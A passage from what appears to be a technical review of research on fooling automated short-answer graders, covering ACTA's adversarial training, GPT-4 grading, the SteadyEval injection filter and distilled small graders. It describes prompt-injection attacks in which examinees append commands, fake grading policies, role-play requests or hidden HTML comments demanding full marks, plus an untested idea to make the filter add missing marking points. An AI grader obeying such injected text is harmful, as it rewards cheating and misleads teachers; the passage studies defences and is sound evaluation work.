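They also argue that training on "strong" gaming answers, those that fool the grader most often, protects the grader better than training on weak ones. The held-out results don't fit this claim well. Training on the two strongest strategies, summaries and mixed answers, gave no protection against copied words, while training on the weaker pair, copied words and summaries, produced the largest improvement in the experiment.

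The number of training examples may matter more than their strength. When ACTA was tested on unfamiliar copied words, the other two strategies could supply only 1,157 gaming answers for training. In the other two tests, the training strategies could supply over 15,000 because they included copied words, which make up 93% of the whole pool. Transfer appeared only in those two tests. A fair comparison would use the same number of gaming answers from each strategy.

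It is also unclear what ACTA learned from those 15,000 answers. It may have learned something general about answers that lack a clear diagnosis, or it may have learned a shortcut, such as treating any long string of medical words as incorrect. The shortcut would catch many mixed answers and summaries, but it would rarely catch a copied phrase of two or three words, and it would reject some honest answers. Researchers could test these explanations by training another copy of ACTA with the same number of ordinary wrong answers, matched for length, and checking whether it rejected mixed answers just as well.

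Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues acknowledge that ACTA did better on strategies it had trained on, which they call a possible sign of overfitting. They suggest limiting overfitting with standard techniques such as dropout and early stopping, which reduce how much a model memorises its training data. These might help with new examples of a known strategy, but seem less likely to help with an entirely new strategy, since the training data would still contain nothing like it.

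Nobody attacked ACTA again after training it. A search like those that found phrases to fool earlier graders could reveal weaknesses that the fixed pool of gaming answers missed, including any that the training created.

### Combining several models

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues also combined ACTA with the four other encoders (ClinicalBERT, BioBERT, SciBERT and BlueBERT), whose original training included medical or scientific text. They tried a majority vote and ridge regression, which learns a weight for each input and penalises large weights.

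| Gaming strategy | Trained on all three: ACTA / vote / ridge | Trained only on the other two: ACTA / vote / ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the case | 1.7% / 1.5% / 1.4% | 6.7% / 5.3% / 4.0% |
| Summary of the case | 3.6% / 2.9% / 2.9% | 4.0% / 3.3% / 2.9% |
| Mixed answers | 4.1% / 3.5% / 3.5% | 6.7% / 7.6% / 6.8% |

Combining the models helped only a little when they had trained on all three strategies. For summaries and mixed answers, the improvement over ACTA alone was about one answer in each test. Ridge regression reduced the rate for unfamiliar copied words to 4.0%, which no single encoder had lowered much. Neither combination beat ACTA alone on unfamiliar mixed answers, although the researchers state that the combinations improved on every individual model for all strategies.

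The 4.0% is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the researchers don't state which answers they used to fit the regression weights. If those included examples of the held-out strategy, it wasn't unfamiliar. Second, the published tables give the same rates before adversarial training (6.1%, 18.9% and 43.5%) for all five encoders and both combinations. Different models are unlikely to agree to three decimal places, so the tables apparently repeat ACTA's own starting figures. Without the combinations' real starting figures, readers can't tell how much of their low rates comes from adversarial training and how much from using several models. Running five encoders also takes more compute than running one, although all of them are tiny compared with an LLM.

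### Comparison with GPT-4

The researchers also had GPT-4 grade 100 answers from each gaming strategy and 100 real ones, without training it on gaming. They tried three prompts: the question and the answer, the same with examples of correct answers added, and the answer and those examples without the question. They report results only for the first prompt, which worked best overall.

GPT-4 accepted 11% of the copied-word answers, 3% of the summaries and 1% of the mixed answers. This is the reverse of the order for ACTA before adversarial training, when mixed answers were by far the best way to fool it. The graders probably differ because ACTA compares an answer as a whole with stored answers, while GPT-4 can detect that it contains several competing diagnoses. With copied words, the researchers found that GPT-4 sometimes worked out the diagnosis from the question and credited the examinee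 with it, even though the answer contained nothing correct. ACTA can't make this mistake because it isn't given the question.

If developers chose examples that fool ACTA to train an LLM grader against gaming, they would use mostly mixed answers, nearly all of which GPT-4 already rejected. Examples of copied words would be more useful for training GPT-4, even though that strategy fooled ACTA least before training.

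With only 100 answers per strategy, small differences are weak evidence. GPT-4's 11% has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 19%, so it is clearly worse than ACTA's 1.7% after training on copied words. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did better than adversarial training on mixed answers, but the difference between one accepted answer out of 100 and about seven out of 175 could easily be chance. GPT-4's advantage over ACTA on *unfamiliar* mixed answers (1% against 6.7%) is more convincing, and the comparison is also fairer because GPT-4 had no training on any of the strategies.

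GPT-4 was less reliable on the 100 real answers, with an accuracy of .93, a precision of .97 and a false positive rate of .06. Those figures imply that it wrongly rejected about five of 67 correct answers and accepted two of 33 incorrect ones. Some of the correct answers it rejected had only small spelling mistakes. ACTA's F1 of .98 on real answers isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's accuracy. ACTA also had thousands of human-scored answers to the same questions, whereas GPT-4 had no reference answers with this prompt.

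### Honest answers and real examinees

Training on thousands of gaming answers, all labelled incorrect, might make ACTA too quick to reject unusual answers. An examinee who gives the right diagnosis and then lists the symptoms that support it will use many words from the case description. Another might give two names for the same disease, such as "Guillain-Barré syndrome" and "acute immune-mediated polyneuropathy", which are both among the sample correct answers to the example question. That response would look a lot like a mixed answer.

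An F1 of about .98 shows that this didn't happen on a large scale, but it doesn't rule out a smaller problem. Suppose 65% of the roughly 10,900 real test answers were correct, the same share as in Suen and colleagues' set of 71 questions. An F1 of .9845 would then mean about 220 grading errors, and an F1 of .975, which also rounds to .98, about 350. F1 also doesn't distinguish between rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues warn that adversarial training must not penalise unusual language, especially from non-native speakers. However, they don't report how many correct answers ACTA rejected before and after training, and they don't compare groups of examinees.

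Earlier results suggest the concern is reasonable. Ding and colleagues found that training a simple grader on answers with shuffled words made it more resistant to several kinds of nonsense. This was their best countermeasure, but it slightly reduced the grader's agreement with human scores on real answers. They also found that the grader rejected almost all of their nonsense answers when it ignored short sequences of letters. But those sequences allow a grader to recognise misspelt words, so ignoring them would also lower the marks of examinees who know the material but spell badly.

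Real examinees would probably also try tricks that the simulation didn't include. In *Fooling it* (Filighera, Steuer and Rensing), people taking a university course had a week to look for weaknesses in a BERT-based grader. They could submit as many answers as they liked and saw only the grader's verdicts. The grader accepted 44 of their 328 incorrect answers (13.4%). The researchers treat this as a lower bound, because participants usually stopped submitting wrong answers once they had found a trick that worked. Some found that the grader ignored negation and accepted answers that meant the opposite of the correct one. None of the three strategies in the ACTA study covers this weakness. The grader also rejected half of the participants' correct answers, so a low false positive rate alone wouldn't have made it a good grader.

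For high-stakes exams, Suen and colleagues intend ACTA to work alongside experts, who would review examinees scoring near or below the passing standard. This should help some honest examinees whose unusual answers ACTA wrongly rejects. It protects less against gaming, because experts would not review an examinee who games enough answers to score well above the standard.

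## SteadyEval: how its answer filter is built and trained

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues tried to make the grader harder to fool. *SteadyEval* (Anghel, Craciun and colleagues, 2026) leaves the grader unchanged and trains a filter that rewrites each answer without injected text before grading. Only the filter receives adversarial training, and the paper describes no teacher or smaller student model, although its subtitle, "Robust LLM Exam Graders via Adversarial Training and Distillation", suggests hardening a large grader and distilling it into a small one.

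The grader is the unmodified Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open LLM with about seven billion weights, and the filter is the same model with a LoRA adapter attached. A school could therefore keep one copy of the weights in memory and turn the adapter on for filtering and off for grading.

### One answer through both pipelines

The 428 answers come from two university exams, one in machine learning (22 examinees, 10 questions) and one in computer networking (26 examinees, 8 questions). Each question has a reference solution and a list of marking points whose weights add up to 10. Most also have a list of common misconceptions that earn no credit.

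Suppose a networking question asks how two protocols differ. An examinee writes one correct sentence, worth 4 out of 10, and adds a command to award full marks.

In the baseline pipeline, the grader receives the question, all the grading material and the attacked answer in one prompt. It writes a short justification and then a score on a final line in a fixed format. A program reads the score from that line and forces it into the permitted range. If the command in the answer works, the score might be 9.

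The filtered pipeline adds a step before grading:

1. The filter receives the question, the marking points and the attacked answer. Its instructions are to remove any attempt to control the grading and to output only the cleaned answer.
2. It writes the answer out again from the beginning, ideally stopping after the one correct sentence.
3. The software puts this cleaned answer into the same grading prompt as before, and the unchanged grader scores it.

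Both models always choose the most probable next token, so identical prompts should produce identical scores. If the filter returns the examinee's sentence exactly, the grader receives the same prompt as for the clean answer and the score shift is zero, however much the command would have changed the score without the filter. If the filter leaves the command in, the grader is as vulnerable as without the filter.

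Clean answers also go through the filter, so the pipeline could have a score shift of zero and still grade badly. For example, if the filter dropped the same key term from the clean answer and every attacked version, their scores would be equal but too low.

Anghel and colleagues describe the position of the injected text in the baseline prompt in two ways. In one description, the injected text follows the answer, which comes last in the prompt. In the other, the injected text comes after the marking points and misconceptions that follow the answer, where a real examinee couldn't write. The end of the prompt is probably a strong position for an attack. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), who built a similar filter for AI agents in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, ran one set of tests only with injections at the end of the data because those worked best. If the second description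 is correct, the baseline may be easier to attack than a real grader.

### The training families

To train the filter, Anghel and colleagues built 500 families of five examples each. A family starts with one examinee's answer to one question. The first example is the clean answer, and the other four are the same answer with different injected text at the end:

- a direct command to override the rubric
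- a false announcement of a new grading policy
- a request that the model play the role of a supportive friend
- a hidden instruction, written as an HTML comment (text that a web browser doesn't display).

All four ask for the maximum score. The five examples share one target output, the answer without any injected text. This target is apparently the examinee's original wording, since the attacked answers' median lengths exceed the targets' by 11 to 27 words, about the length of the injected text.

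This is adversarial training with a fixed pool of attacks. It needs no human scores because the training target is a text. A developer could build such families from any set of answers known to be honest, including unmarked ones.

The training set contains 450 families (2,250 examples) and the validation set contains 50 (250 examples). Anghel and colleagues kept each family within one set, because a filter trained on one version of an answer would already have trained on the correct output for the other four. In their introduction, they say the families also include harmless paraphrases, but the training set they describe contains none.

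### What the filter learns from a shared target

For each example, the filter receives a prompt $P(q, r, A_k(a))$ containing its instructions, the question $q$, the marking points $r$ and one version of the answer. Here $A_0(a)$ is the clean answer, and $A_1(a)$ to $A_4(a)$ are the attacked versions. If $c$ is the shared target and $\phi$ stands for the adapter's weights, the loss for one family is

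$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{k=0}^{4} \sum_{t} \log p_\phi\big(c_t \mid P(q, r, A_k(a)),\, c_{<t}\big)$$

The inner sum covers only the target's tokens. Anghel and colleagues mask the prompt, so errors in predicting its tokens don't add to the loss. Without the mask, the model would also be trained to predict the injected commands, and much of the loss would come from text that the filter never has to write.

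For every version, the loss is lowest when the filter puts all its probability on the same text $c$. Injected text that changes the output therefore increases the loss, even though the loss doesn't compare the five outputs with one another. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use the same principle in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They train a model to repeat its response to a plain prompt when the prompt also contains a misleading hint or a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training).

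For consistency training, Irpan and colleagues require the targets to come from the model being trained, because imitating an older or weaker model can reduce the trained model's abilities. SteadyEval's targets come from examinees, so its training isn't consistency training in this strict sense. Any loss of general ability matters less in SteadyEval, because the adapted model only filters answers and the grader runs without the adapter.

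Because the injected text always comes last, the filter only has to copy the original answer and then produce a special token that ends the output. The correct output is the same for all five versions of an answer. The filter should stop when a clean answer ends or when the injected text begins, and it must not obey that text. It could therefore reach a very low loss just by copying until it comes to something that looks like one of the four attacks.

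The adapter has rank 16 (the inner dimension of its two thin matrices) and covers the attention and feed-forward layers. Training runs for five epochs (passes through the training set) in batches of 16, which gives about 700 updates in total. When an example exceeds 1,024 tokens, the software cuts the beginning of the prompt and keeps the whole target.

### Why a filter and not a hardened grader

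Anghel and colleagues prefer a filter because it leaves the scoring model fixed, so adversarial training can't change how the grader marks a given text. It also keeps robustness separate from scoring, and the same filter can work with different graders. Wang and colleagues make a similar case for DataFilter, which can protect closed-weight commercial models. A filter is also easier to inspect, because a teacher can compare the cleaned answer with the original and see which words are missing, whereas a hardened grader gives no direct record of what it ignored.

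Keeping the grader's weights fixed does not guarantee that honest answers receive the same scores, because the filter may reword them before they are graded. Networking answers are often short, and marks can depend on an exact protocol name or abbreviation, so even a small deletion can lower the mark. Anghel and colleagues suggest filtering only the answers that look like attacks. This would leave most honest answers unchanged, but it would require a reliable detector.

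The filter is also an LLM that processes untrusted text. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) warns that injected text can manipulate the model meant to remove it. This could be especially harmful for SteadyEval because the filter's prompt includes the marking points. An examinee could ask the filter to add any marking points the answer lacks. If that worked, the grader would receive a good answer with nothing suspicious in it and would give it a high score. None of the four attacks uses this method.

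It is not yet known whether a filter protects better than a hardened grader. Anghel and colleagues did not train a grader end to end on the same attacked answers, and they call that comparison a natural next step.

### What "distillation" could mean here

Anghel and colleagues use the word "distillation" in their title but never in the body of the paper, and nothing they describe fits its usual meaning.

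The filter's training most resembles knowledge distillation in its loss, which has the same form as the loss for response-based distillation. However, the target answers seem to be the examinees' own, which a developer already has before adding any attack. If a larger LLM had written the cleaned answers instead, the filter would be that LLM's student model.

Some researchers use distillation terms more loosely. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), the "teacher" is a model that receives a harmful request directly, and the "student" receives the same request disguised as a jailbreak. SteadyEval's clean answer is only loosely analogous to a teacher for its four attacked versions, because the teacher in that method is a model with behaviour worth copying, while SteadyEval's targets don't record any model's behaviour.

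The word may lead readers to expect a grader that needs less compute. SteadyEval needs more than its grader alone, since every answer takes an extra pass through a model with seven billion weights. The extra pass is fairly short for these exams because the median cleaned answer is 35 words long. Removing injected text also leaves the grader with less to process. Longer answers would need more compute, and the limit of 256 output tokens would cut off an essay.

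SteadyEval could still serve as a teacher for distillation in the usual sense. A developer could collect the scores that the whole pipeline gives to attacked answers and train a single model to give those scores without a filter. This would remove the extra pass, but the new model would also learn to repeat any unfair deductions that the filter had caused for honest examinees. Anghel and colleagues report no such experiment.

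### Limits of the design

The study's design gives little evidence of whether the filter removes attacks other than the four it was trained on, which it must do to be useful. The training families and the test answers come from the same two exams, and their attacks belong to the same four classes. Anghel and colleagues used the 50 validation families to select the model and had no separate test set. They recommend that future work test the filter on questions left out of training.

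The number of families is also puzzling. The paper reports selecting one answer for each combination of examinee and question, which would give at most 428 families from the exams it describes. It reports 500 and doesn't explain the other 72. The extra families may come from exam records that the evaluation left out, or some answers may appear in more than one family. In the second case, copies of the same answer could end up on both sides of the split even though each family stayed together.

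If the 500 families include all 428 test answers, the filter was trained on at least 378 of them, because the validation set holds only 50. Its training data would have paired those answers with the same kinds of attack and the correct output, so a good test result could partly reflect memorisation.

Another problem is that three of the four attacks have opening and closing tags that label the text between them as an attack, which no real examinee would include. The fourth is inside an HTML comment. A few lines of code could delete the tagged text and any HTML comments, recovering the clean answer in all four cases. Anghel and colleagues list fixed rules of this kind among the defences that future work should compare with theirs. Without that comparison, even a perfect result couldn't show whether the filter had learned to recognise manipulation or only the tags.

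Such a rule would be useless against an unlabelled command. *PISanitizer* (2025), which describes another method for removing injected text, explains that the task normally requires understanding intent. Deleting every command wouldn't work either, because some are harmless. Wang and colleagues give the example of a to-do list in an email. A networking answer might also need to include a configuration command.

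DataFilter had a broader test than SteadyEval, although its loss has the same form and its base model is about the same size.

| | SteadyEval | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Source of training texts | Two exams (450 families) | A general instruction dataset (about 19,000 samples) |
| Position of injected text in training | End of the answer | Start (20%), end (20%) or a random point in between (60%) |
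| Test data | The same two exams | Other datasets |
| Test attacks | The same four classes | Several kinds, including wordings absent from training |

On average, DataFilter reduced the attack success rate from over 40% to about 2%, where success generally meant that the protected model carried out the injected instruction. A filter of this kind can therefore work on unfamiliar tasks and wordings, at least when its training data are varied enough. Wang and colleagues did not test DataFilter on exam grading or on attacks that a computer optimises against the defence. SteadyEval's training data are much narrower. An examinee could create an attack that the filter had never trained on just by moving the command from the end of the answer to the first line.

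## SteadyEval: what its tests show

Anghel and colleagues tested the filter on the exams and attack classes they had used to train it, so the results should be close to the best it can achieve. After filtering, injected text no longer raised scores on average. But individual scores stayed about as unstable as before, and in networking they moved further from the human marks.

### The test

The 428 answers came from two exams, 220 from machine learning and 208 from networking. Each pipeline scored five versions of every answer, one clean and four attacked, for a total of 2,140 scores per pipeline. Both models used greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token). Two human raters had also scored every answer from 1 to 10, and the average of their scores is the human reference.

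An attack succeeds if it raises the score by at least 2 points over the clean version in the same pipeline. The *consistency spread* is the highest minus the lowest score $s_v$ over the five versions $v$ of an answer:

$$CS = \max_v s_v - \min_v s_v$$

Suppose the clean version gets a 4 and the attacked versions get 4, 9, 5 and 4. One of the four attacks has succeeded, the mean score shift is 1.5, and the consistency spread is 5.

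### An average near zero

The attacks raised scores by an average of 1.23 points without the filter, and the mean shift with the filter was −0.05 points. Anghel and colleagues conclude that the filter "largely neutralizes" the inflation, which is true of the average over both exams but not of either exam alone.

| Exam | Mean shift: no filter | Mean shift: filter | Standard deviation: no filter | Standard deviation: filter |
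|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | +0.57 | −0.86 | 4.29 | 4.56 |
| Networking | +1.95 | +0.82 | 3.30 | 3.39 |
| Both | +1.23 | −0.05 | 3.90 | 4.12 |

With the filter, attacks still raised networking scores by 0.82 points (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 1.18), while machine-learning scores fell by 0.86 (−1.35 to −0.38). Both intervals exclude zero, so neither shift is likely to be due to chance. The two shifts nearly cancel in the pooled mean because the exams have about the same number of answers. If there had been twice as many networking answers as machine-learning answers, the pooled mean shift would have been about +0.26.

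The standard deviations matter more, because if the filter cleaned perfectly, the grader would receive the same prompt for all five versions of an answer, and every shift and the standard deviation would be exactly 0. With the filter, the standard deviation was 4.12, slightly higher than without it. The interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the shifts, also widened, from between 0 and +4 without the filter to between −2.5 and +3 with it, although Anghel and colleagues write that it "narrows".

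Some changes are very large. In at least a quarter of cases in the machine-learning exam, the filtered attacked answer scored 5 or more points below the filtered clean answer. Anghel and colleagues suggest that the filter sometimes removes phrases that the grader had rewarded too generously. But removing such a phrase from both the clean and attacked versions would leave their scores equal, so the filter must have treated the two versions differently.

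The filter could have shifted the scores by leaving some of the injected text in place or by changing the examinee's own words. These faults need different remedies, but the scores don't show which one occurred. Even a positive shift doesn't prove that injected text got through, because the filter may have cut something useful from the clean version. Anghel and colleagues inspected some of the filter's outputs and found that it mostly removed text addressed to the grader, but sometimes reworded or compressed the answer. They don't report how often the output matched the original answer exactly. Since they stored every output in a database, they could count this without running either model again.

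Blank answers may explain part of the larger inflation in networking. *EvalCouncil* (Anghel, Craciun and colleagues, 2025) appears to have graded the same answers, since the numbers of examinees and questions match, and it reports high rates of non-response on three of the eight networking questions. An injected command can raise the score most on a blank answer, because the clean score is at or near the minimum. The filter should return nothing for such an answer, but the SteadyEval results don't separate blank answers from the rest.

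### What the success rates count

The filter's effect varied a lot between attack classes. The first two columns of figures cover both exams, and the last two show the rate without the filter and then with it.

| Attack | Success: no filter | Success: filter | Machine learning only | Networking only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 41.5% | 35.9% | 36.4% → 27.3% | 46.6% → 42.8% |
| False grading policy | 53.9% | 27.0% | 39.5% → 26.4% | 67.3% → 26.9% |
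| Supportive friend | 33.2% | 34.7% | 32.7% → 27.7% | 33.7% → 40.9% |
| Hidden HTML comment | 44.2% | 31.1% | 37.7% → 23.2% | 51.0% → 38.5% |

The filter helped most clearly against the false grading policy, halving its success rate. It had little effect on direct commands and no measurable effect on the request to act as a supportive friend. In the networking exam, the friend attack succeeded more often with the filter, although the confidence intervals overlap and the increase could be chance. If the threshold is lowered so that any rise in the score counts as a success, however, the filter reduces the friend attack's success rate over both exams from 46.3% to 37.1%.

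Anghel and colleagues suggest that direct commands are hard to separate from an answer because the commands are short, and that the filter often keeps role-play because role-play sounds more natural. These explanations are doubtful because both attacks came inside the same labelled tags as the false grading policy. A filter that had learned to stop copying at the opening tag would have removed all three equally well.

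Another possibility is that many of the remaining successes have little to do with the attacks. The success rate counts every rise of 2 points or more, whatever caused it, and the grader's score also changes when its prompt is reworded in ways that shouldn't matter. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, since the prompts differ. Some of these rewordings raise the score and others lower it, but the success rate counts only the rises.

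Without the filter, for example, the friend attack on the machine-learning exam "succeeded" 32.7% of the time, but its mean shift was −0.04, so on average it gained the examinee nothing. Large falls in other scores must have balanced those rises.

If the filtered pipeline's results roughly followed a normal distribution with their mean of −0.05 and standard deviation of 4.12, about 31% would be +2 or above. The actual success rate over all four attacks was 31.5%. The match is partly luck, because the scores are whole numbers and the real distribution has a tall peak at zero. Still, a success rate of nearly a third is compatible with attacks that have no upward effect on average.

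A pipeline that moves scores by several points for no good reason is a bad grader, and this movement also means that the success rate can't show how much injected text the filter missed. As a control, researchers could add a harmless sentence of similar length to each answer, such as "I checked this answer twice", and measure how often the score rose by 2 points. Only a success rate above that level would be evidence of manipulation. Reporting falls of 2 points or more alongside the rises would need no extra tests and would provide much of the same information.

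The noise also complicates comparisons with other defences. With PIGuard in front of Llama-3.1-8B, hand-written commands raised the score in 7% of attempts. By the same standard, scores rose in 29% to 41% of attempts for the four attacks on SteadyEval. But PIGuard's figure contains little of this noise, because Li and colleagues gave each answer its clean score whenever PIGuard detected an attack, whereas SteadyEval had to produce a cleaned answer and grade it again.

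### Stability across the five versions

The consistency spread is the gap between the best and worst scores for the same answer, so it measures instability in both directions. On a scale from 1 to 10, its pooled mean was 4.18 points without the filter and 4.19 with it. The exams again differed, as the filter's addition saw the mean spread fall from 4.90 to 3.55 in machine learning but rise from 3.80 to 4.53 in networking.

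The most likely explanation for the remaining instability is that the filter usually failed to turn the five versions into the same text. Anghel and colleagues attribute the instability partly to unclear rubrics and to randomness inside the model. An unclear rubric can make a grader sensitive to wording, but all five versions share the same rubric, so it can't produce different scores from identical prompts. Greedy decoding removes the usual source of randomness. Small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware can occasionally change a token, but they are unlikely to produce an average spread of 4 points.

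The pooled mean spreads also appear to underweight the machine learning exam. It supplied 51% of the answers, but the published means can be reproduced only if it counts for about 35%. Leaving out five of its ten questions would give it roughly that share, but its confidence intervals are about as narrow as they would be with all 220 answers, so the cause is unclear. Weighting the exams by their real numbers of answers gives a mean spread of 4.37 without the filter and 4.03 with it, a small improvement where the published means show none.

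The improvement in machine learning is uncertain. No attacked answer can have a shift larger than the spread of its own five versions, so shifts should be smaller than spreads overall. But the published means and standard deviations for the filtered machine-learning answers imply root-mean-square values of 4.64 points for the shift and 4.59 for the spread, which is impossible if both describe the same scores. Either the two results cover different answers, or the shifts compare the filtered attacked answers with something other than the filtered clean ones. The networking figures pass the same check.

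### Agreement with the human raters

Resisting manipulation is of little use if the marks are wrong, so the table shows the MAE against the human reference, first without the filter and then with it. The last column corrects the weighting of the two exams.

| Answers | Machine learning | Networking | Both, as published | Both, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.15 → 2.22 | 2.28 → 3.02 | 2.23 → 2.74 | 2.21 → 2.61 |
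| Clean | 2.81 → 2.25 | 2.59 → 3.27 | 2.67 → 2.91 | 2.70 → 2.75 |
| Attacked | 2.00 → 2.21 | 2.21 → 2.96 | 2.14 → 2.70 | 2.10 → 2.57 |

With the filter, the overall MAE rose from 2.23 to 2.74, but four fifths of the scores behind those figures belong to attacked answers. In most real exams nearly all answers would be honest, so the clean row is more relevant. In that row the published MAE rose less, from 2.67 to 2.91, and the increase almost disappears after reweighting.

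Neither average describes what would happen in a real course, though, because the filter's effect differed by subject. It moved the scores for clean machine-learning answers about half a point closer to the human marks, and those for clean networking answers about 0.7 points further away.

Oddly, the attacked row shows that the grader without the filter agreed with the human raters better when examinees attacked it. Anghel and colleagues explain that this can happen by accident. Suppose the raters score an answer 8 and the grader scores it 5, an error of 3 points. If an injected command raises the grader's score to 7, the error shrinks to 1 point, even though the grader has followed an instruction it should have ignored. A filter that removes the command restores the score of 5 and the 3-point error.

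When a grader is too harsh, the inflation from an attack partly offsets the harshness, so removing it makes the MAE worse. The increase from 2.14 to 2.70 on attacked answers therefore isn't good evidence against the filter. The offset helps only examinees who cheat, and it would disappear if somebody corrected the grader's harshness.

The explanation fits networking better than machine learning. In machine learning, attacks raised the unfiltered scores by only 0.57 points on average but lowered the MAE by 0.81. Inflation alone can't reduce the average error by more than the average rise, so some scores must also have moved down towards the human marks. The injected text could have pushed the grader towards a middling or fairly high score regardless of the answer. Its scores would then be close to the human average but of little use to the teacher.

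An MAE above 2 also has to be judged against how much human graders disagree. Anghel and colleagues state that the filtered pipeline's errors in machine learning fall within the range of variation between human graders, but they don't report how much their two raters disagreed.

*GradeAgentOps* (Anghel, Anghel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same research group, offers some comparison. It graded 1,000 answers from a different exam with Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times the size of Mistral-7B. Its best configuration had an MAE of 1.935 on a scale from 0 to 10, measured against one expert. Its quadratic weighted kappa with that expert was 0.652, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.678 between the two experts. A model can therefore have an MAE of about 2 and still agree with an expert nearly as well as another expert does. But a single expert's marks are noisier than the average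 of two raters, so SteadyEval's MAE of 2.25 in machine learning is less impressive than it looks next to 1.935.

The earlier system, EvalCouncil, is a closer match because it apparently graded the same answers. Four small open models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct, each graded an answer, and a fifth model settled the final score. EvalCouncil's MAE against the average of the two human scores was 0.85 in machine learning and 1.94 in networking, while SteadyEval's unfiltered grader had errors of 2.81 and 2.59 on clean answers. EvalCouncil faced no attacks and used more models and a different prompt, so it isn't an alternative defence. But its results suggest that much of SteadyEval's error comes from the grader's setup rather than from injection.

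### Does the filter make honest scores too low?

Anghel and colleagues say that the filtered pipeline scores networking answers too low because the filter removes or changes words that deserve partial credit. This is plausible for some questions. For example, *EvalCouncil* reports that examinees had to calculate a subnet address and write an IPv6 address in its short form.

The evidence for under-scoring comes from comparing the filtered pipeline's scores on clean answers with those of a panel made up of the unfiltered pipeline and the two human raters. The filtered scores were 0.76 points below the panel's average in machine learning and 2.21 points below it in networking.

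Elsewhere in the paper, however, Anghel and colleagues report that adding the filter raised clean scores by 1.84 points in machine learning and 0.62 in networking. If so, the filter can't be the reason those scores are too low.

A short calculation shows that the two results can't both be right as printed. Let $b$ be the mean clean networking score without the filter, $g$ the mean with the filter, and $h$ the mean human score. The panel has three members, so its average is about $(b + 2h)/3$, and the published figures give

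$$g - \frac{b + 2h}{3} = -2.21, \qquad g - b = +0.62.$$

Substituting $b + 0.62$ for $g$ gives $b - h \approx -4.2$, so the unfiltered grader would have to score clean networking answers about 4.2 points below the human raters on average. But its MAE on those answers was 2.59, and the magnitude of the mean error can't exceed the MAE. The machine-learning figures lead to the same contradiction, with a gap of 3.9 points and an MAE of 2.81.

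The most likely explanation is that the change has the wrong sign and the filter *lowered* clean scores by 1.84 and 0.62 points. In networking, the unfiltered grader would then be about 2.4 points below the human raters and the filtered pipeline about 3.0 points below, which fits the published MAEs of 2.59 and 3.27. A sign error in the panel comparison is less likely, because the unfiltered grader would then be 2.4 points above the human raters and inflation would have raised its MAE under attack, but its MAE fell.

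For machine learning, if the sign is reversed, the unfiltered grader scores about 1.6 points above the human raters and the filtered pipeline about 0.2 points below. This removes the contradiction on clean answers but leaves a smaller one on attacked answers, where the mean error would be 2.2, more than the published MAE of 2.00. The unexplained differences between the machine-learning tables may be the cause.

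If this reading is correct, Anghel and colleagues are right that the filtered pipeline under-scores networking answers but mostly wrong about the cause, because about 2.4 of the 3.0 missing points were already lost without the filter. They also describe the unfiltered grader as well calibrated in networking, which is hard to reconcile with an MAE of 2.59 under any reading.

It would also explain why the filter seemed to help on one exam and hurt on the other, because lowering every score brings a generous grader closer to the human marks and takes a harsh one further away. The better agreement on the machine learning exam would then not show that the filter had improved the grading. Anghel and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from removing injected content and leading phrases, but clean answers contain no injected content.

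### Calibration and human review

Anghel and colleagues call SteadyEval a proof of concept and say that each course would need its own validation and calibration before use. They suggest using a small set of human-scored answers to estimate and correct the pipeline's scoring errors. They also want human graders to make the final decision, paying particular attention to scores near grade boundaries, and to have what the filter removes checked regularly. These checks are partly for fairness, because an examinee writing in a second language might use phrases that resemble instructions, and the filter might delete them.

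Calibration could help with the low networking scores. If the pipeline is about 3 points too harsh on average, a teacher can add 3 points to each score, which would also remove the accidental benefit of inflation. But adding the same number to every score doesn't change the differences between them, except where scores reach the maximum. The mean consistency spread in networking would still be around 4.5 points, and injected text would still raise scores by up to 0.82 points on average. The human-scored answers used for calibration also have to be free of injections, because inflated scores would make the grader look less harsh than it is.

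Reviewing scores near grade boundaries has a similar weakness. It works when errors are small, because then only examinees close to a boundary can end up on the wrong side. An error of 4 or 5 points can turn a clear pass into a clear fail, and nobody would check it because the score would not be near the boundary. Anghel and colleagues also suggest sending unstable cases to a human grader. This seems more promising, but it would require grading several versions of each answer, at several times the cost.

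A better grader might solve more of these problems than calibration would. If a school paired the filter with a newer model that gives similar scores to slightly different wordings, the five cleaned versions would receive closer scores even if the filter didn't make them identical. But a newer model may also need the filter less. In tests on academic papers, *Prompting Science Report 5* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that injections raised the scores given by older and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini by nearly 20 percentage points on average, much more than those given by recent models. Gemini 3 Pro was still vulnerable to long injections at the beginning or in the middle of longer papers, positions that SteadyEval's tests leave out.

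## Small graders trained on a larger model's judgements

SteadyEval uses adversarial training without distillation. Several research groups have used distillation, training a small grader on a larger model's judgements, with fairly good accuracy. But none of the exam graders below appears to have been given adversarial answers. A model that checks answers to reasoning questions against a reference comes closest to combining the two methods.

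### Copying a teacher's probabilities

In *Knowledge Distillation of LLMs for Automatic Scoring of Science Assessments*, Latif, Fang and colleagues (2023) wanted to build a grader that could run on school tablets and cheap laptops. The teacher models were BERT-type, with 110 to 114 million weights. The paper calls them LLMs, but they output a probability for each possible score rather than text. The student model had about 30,000 weights, nearly 4,000 times fewer. The researchers trained it on both the human scores and the teacher's probabilities, much as Hinton and colleagues proposed, but without a raised temperature.

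The answers averaged 15 words. The table shows how often each model gave the same score as the human expert.

| Questions | Answers | Teacher | Student model | Small network without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven science tasks | 6,684 | 89.1% | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| Bathtub | 1,145 | 93.8% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
| Falling Weights | 1,148 | 90.4% | 88.8% | 86.5% |
| Gelatin | 1,142 | 87.1% | 78.0% | 73.9% |

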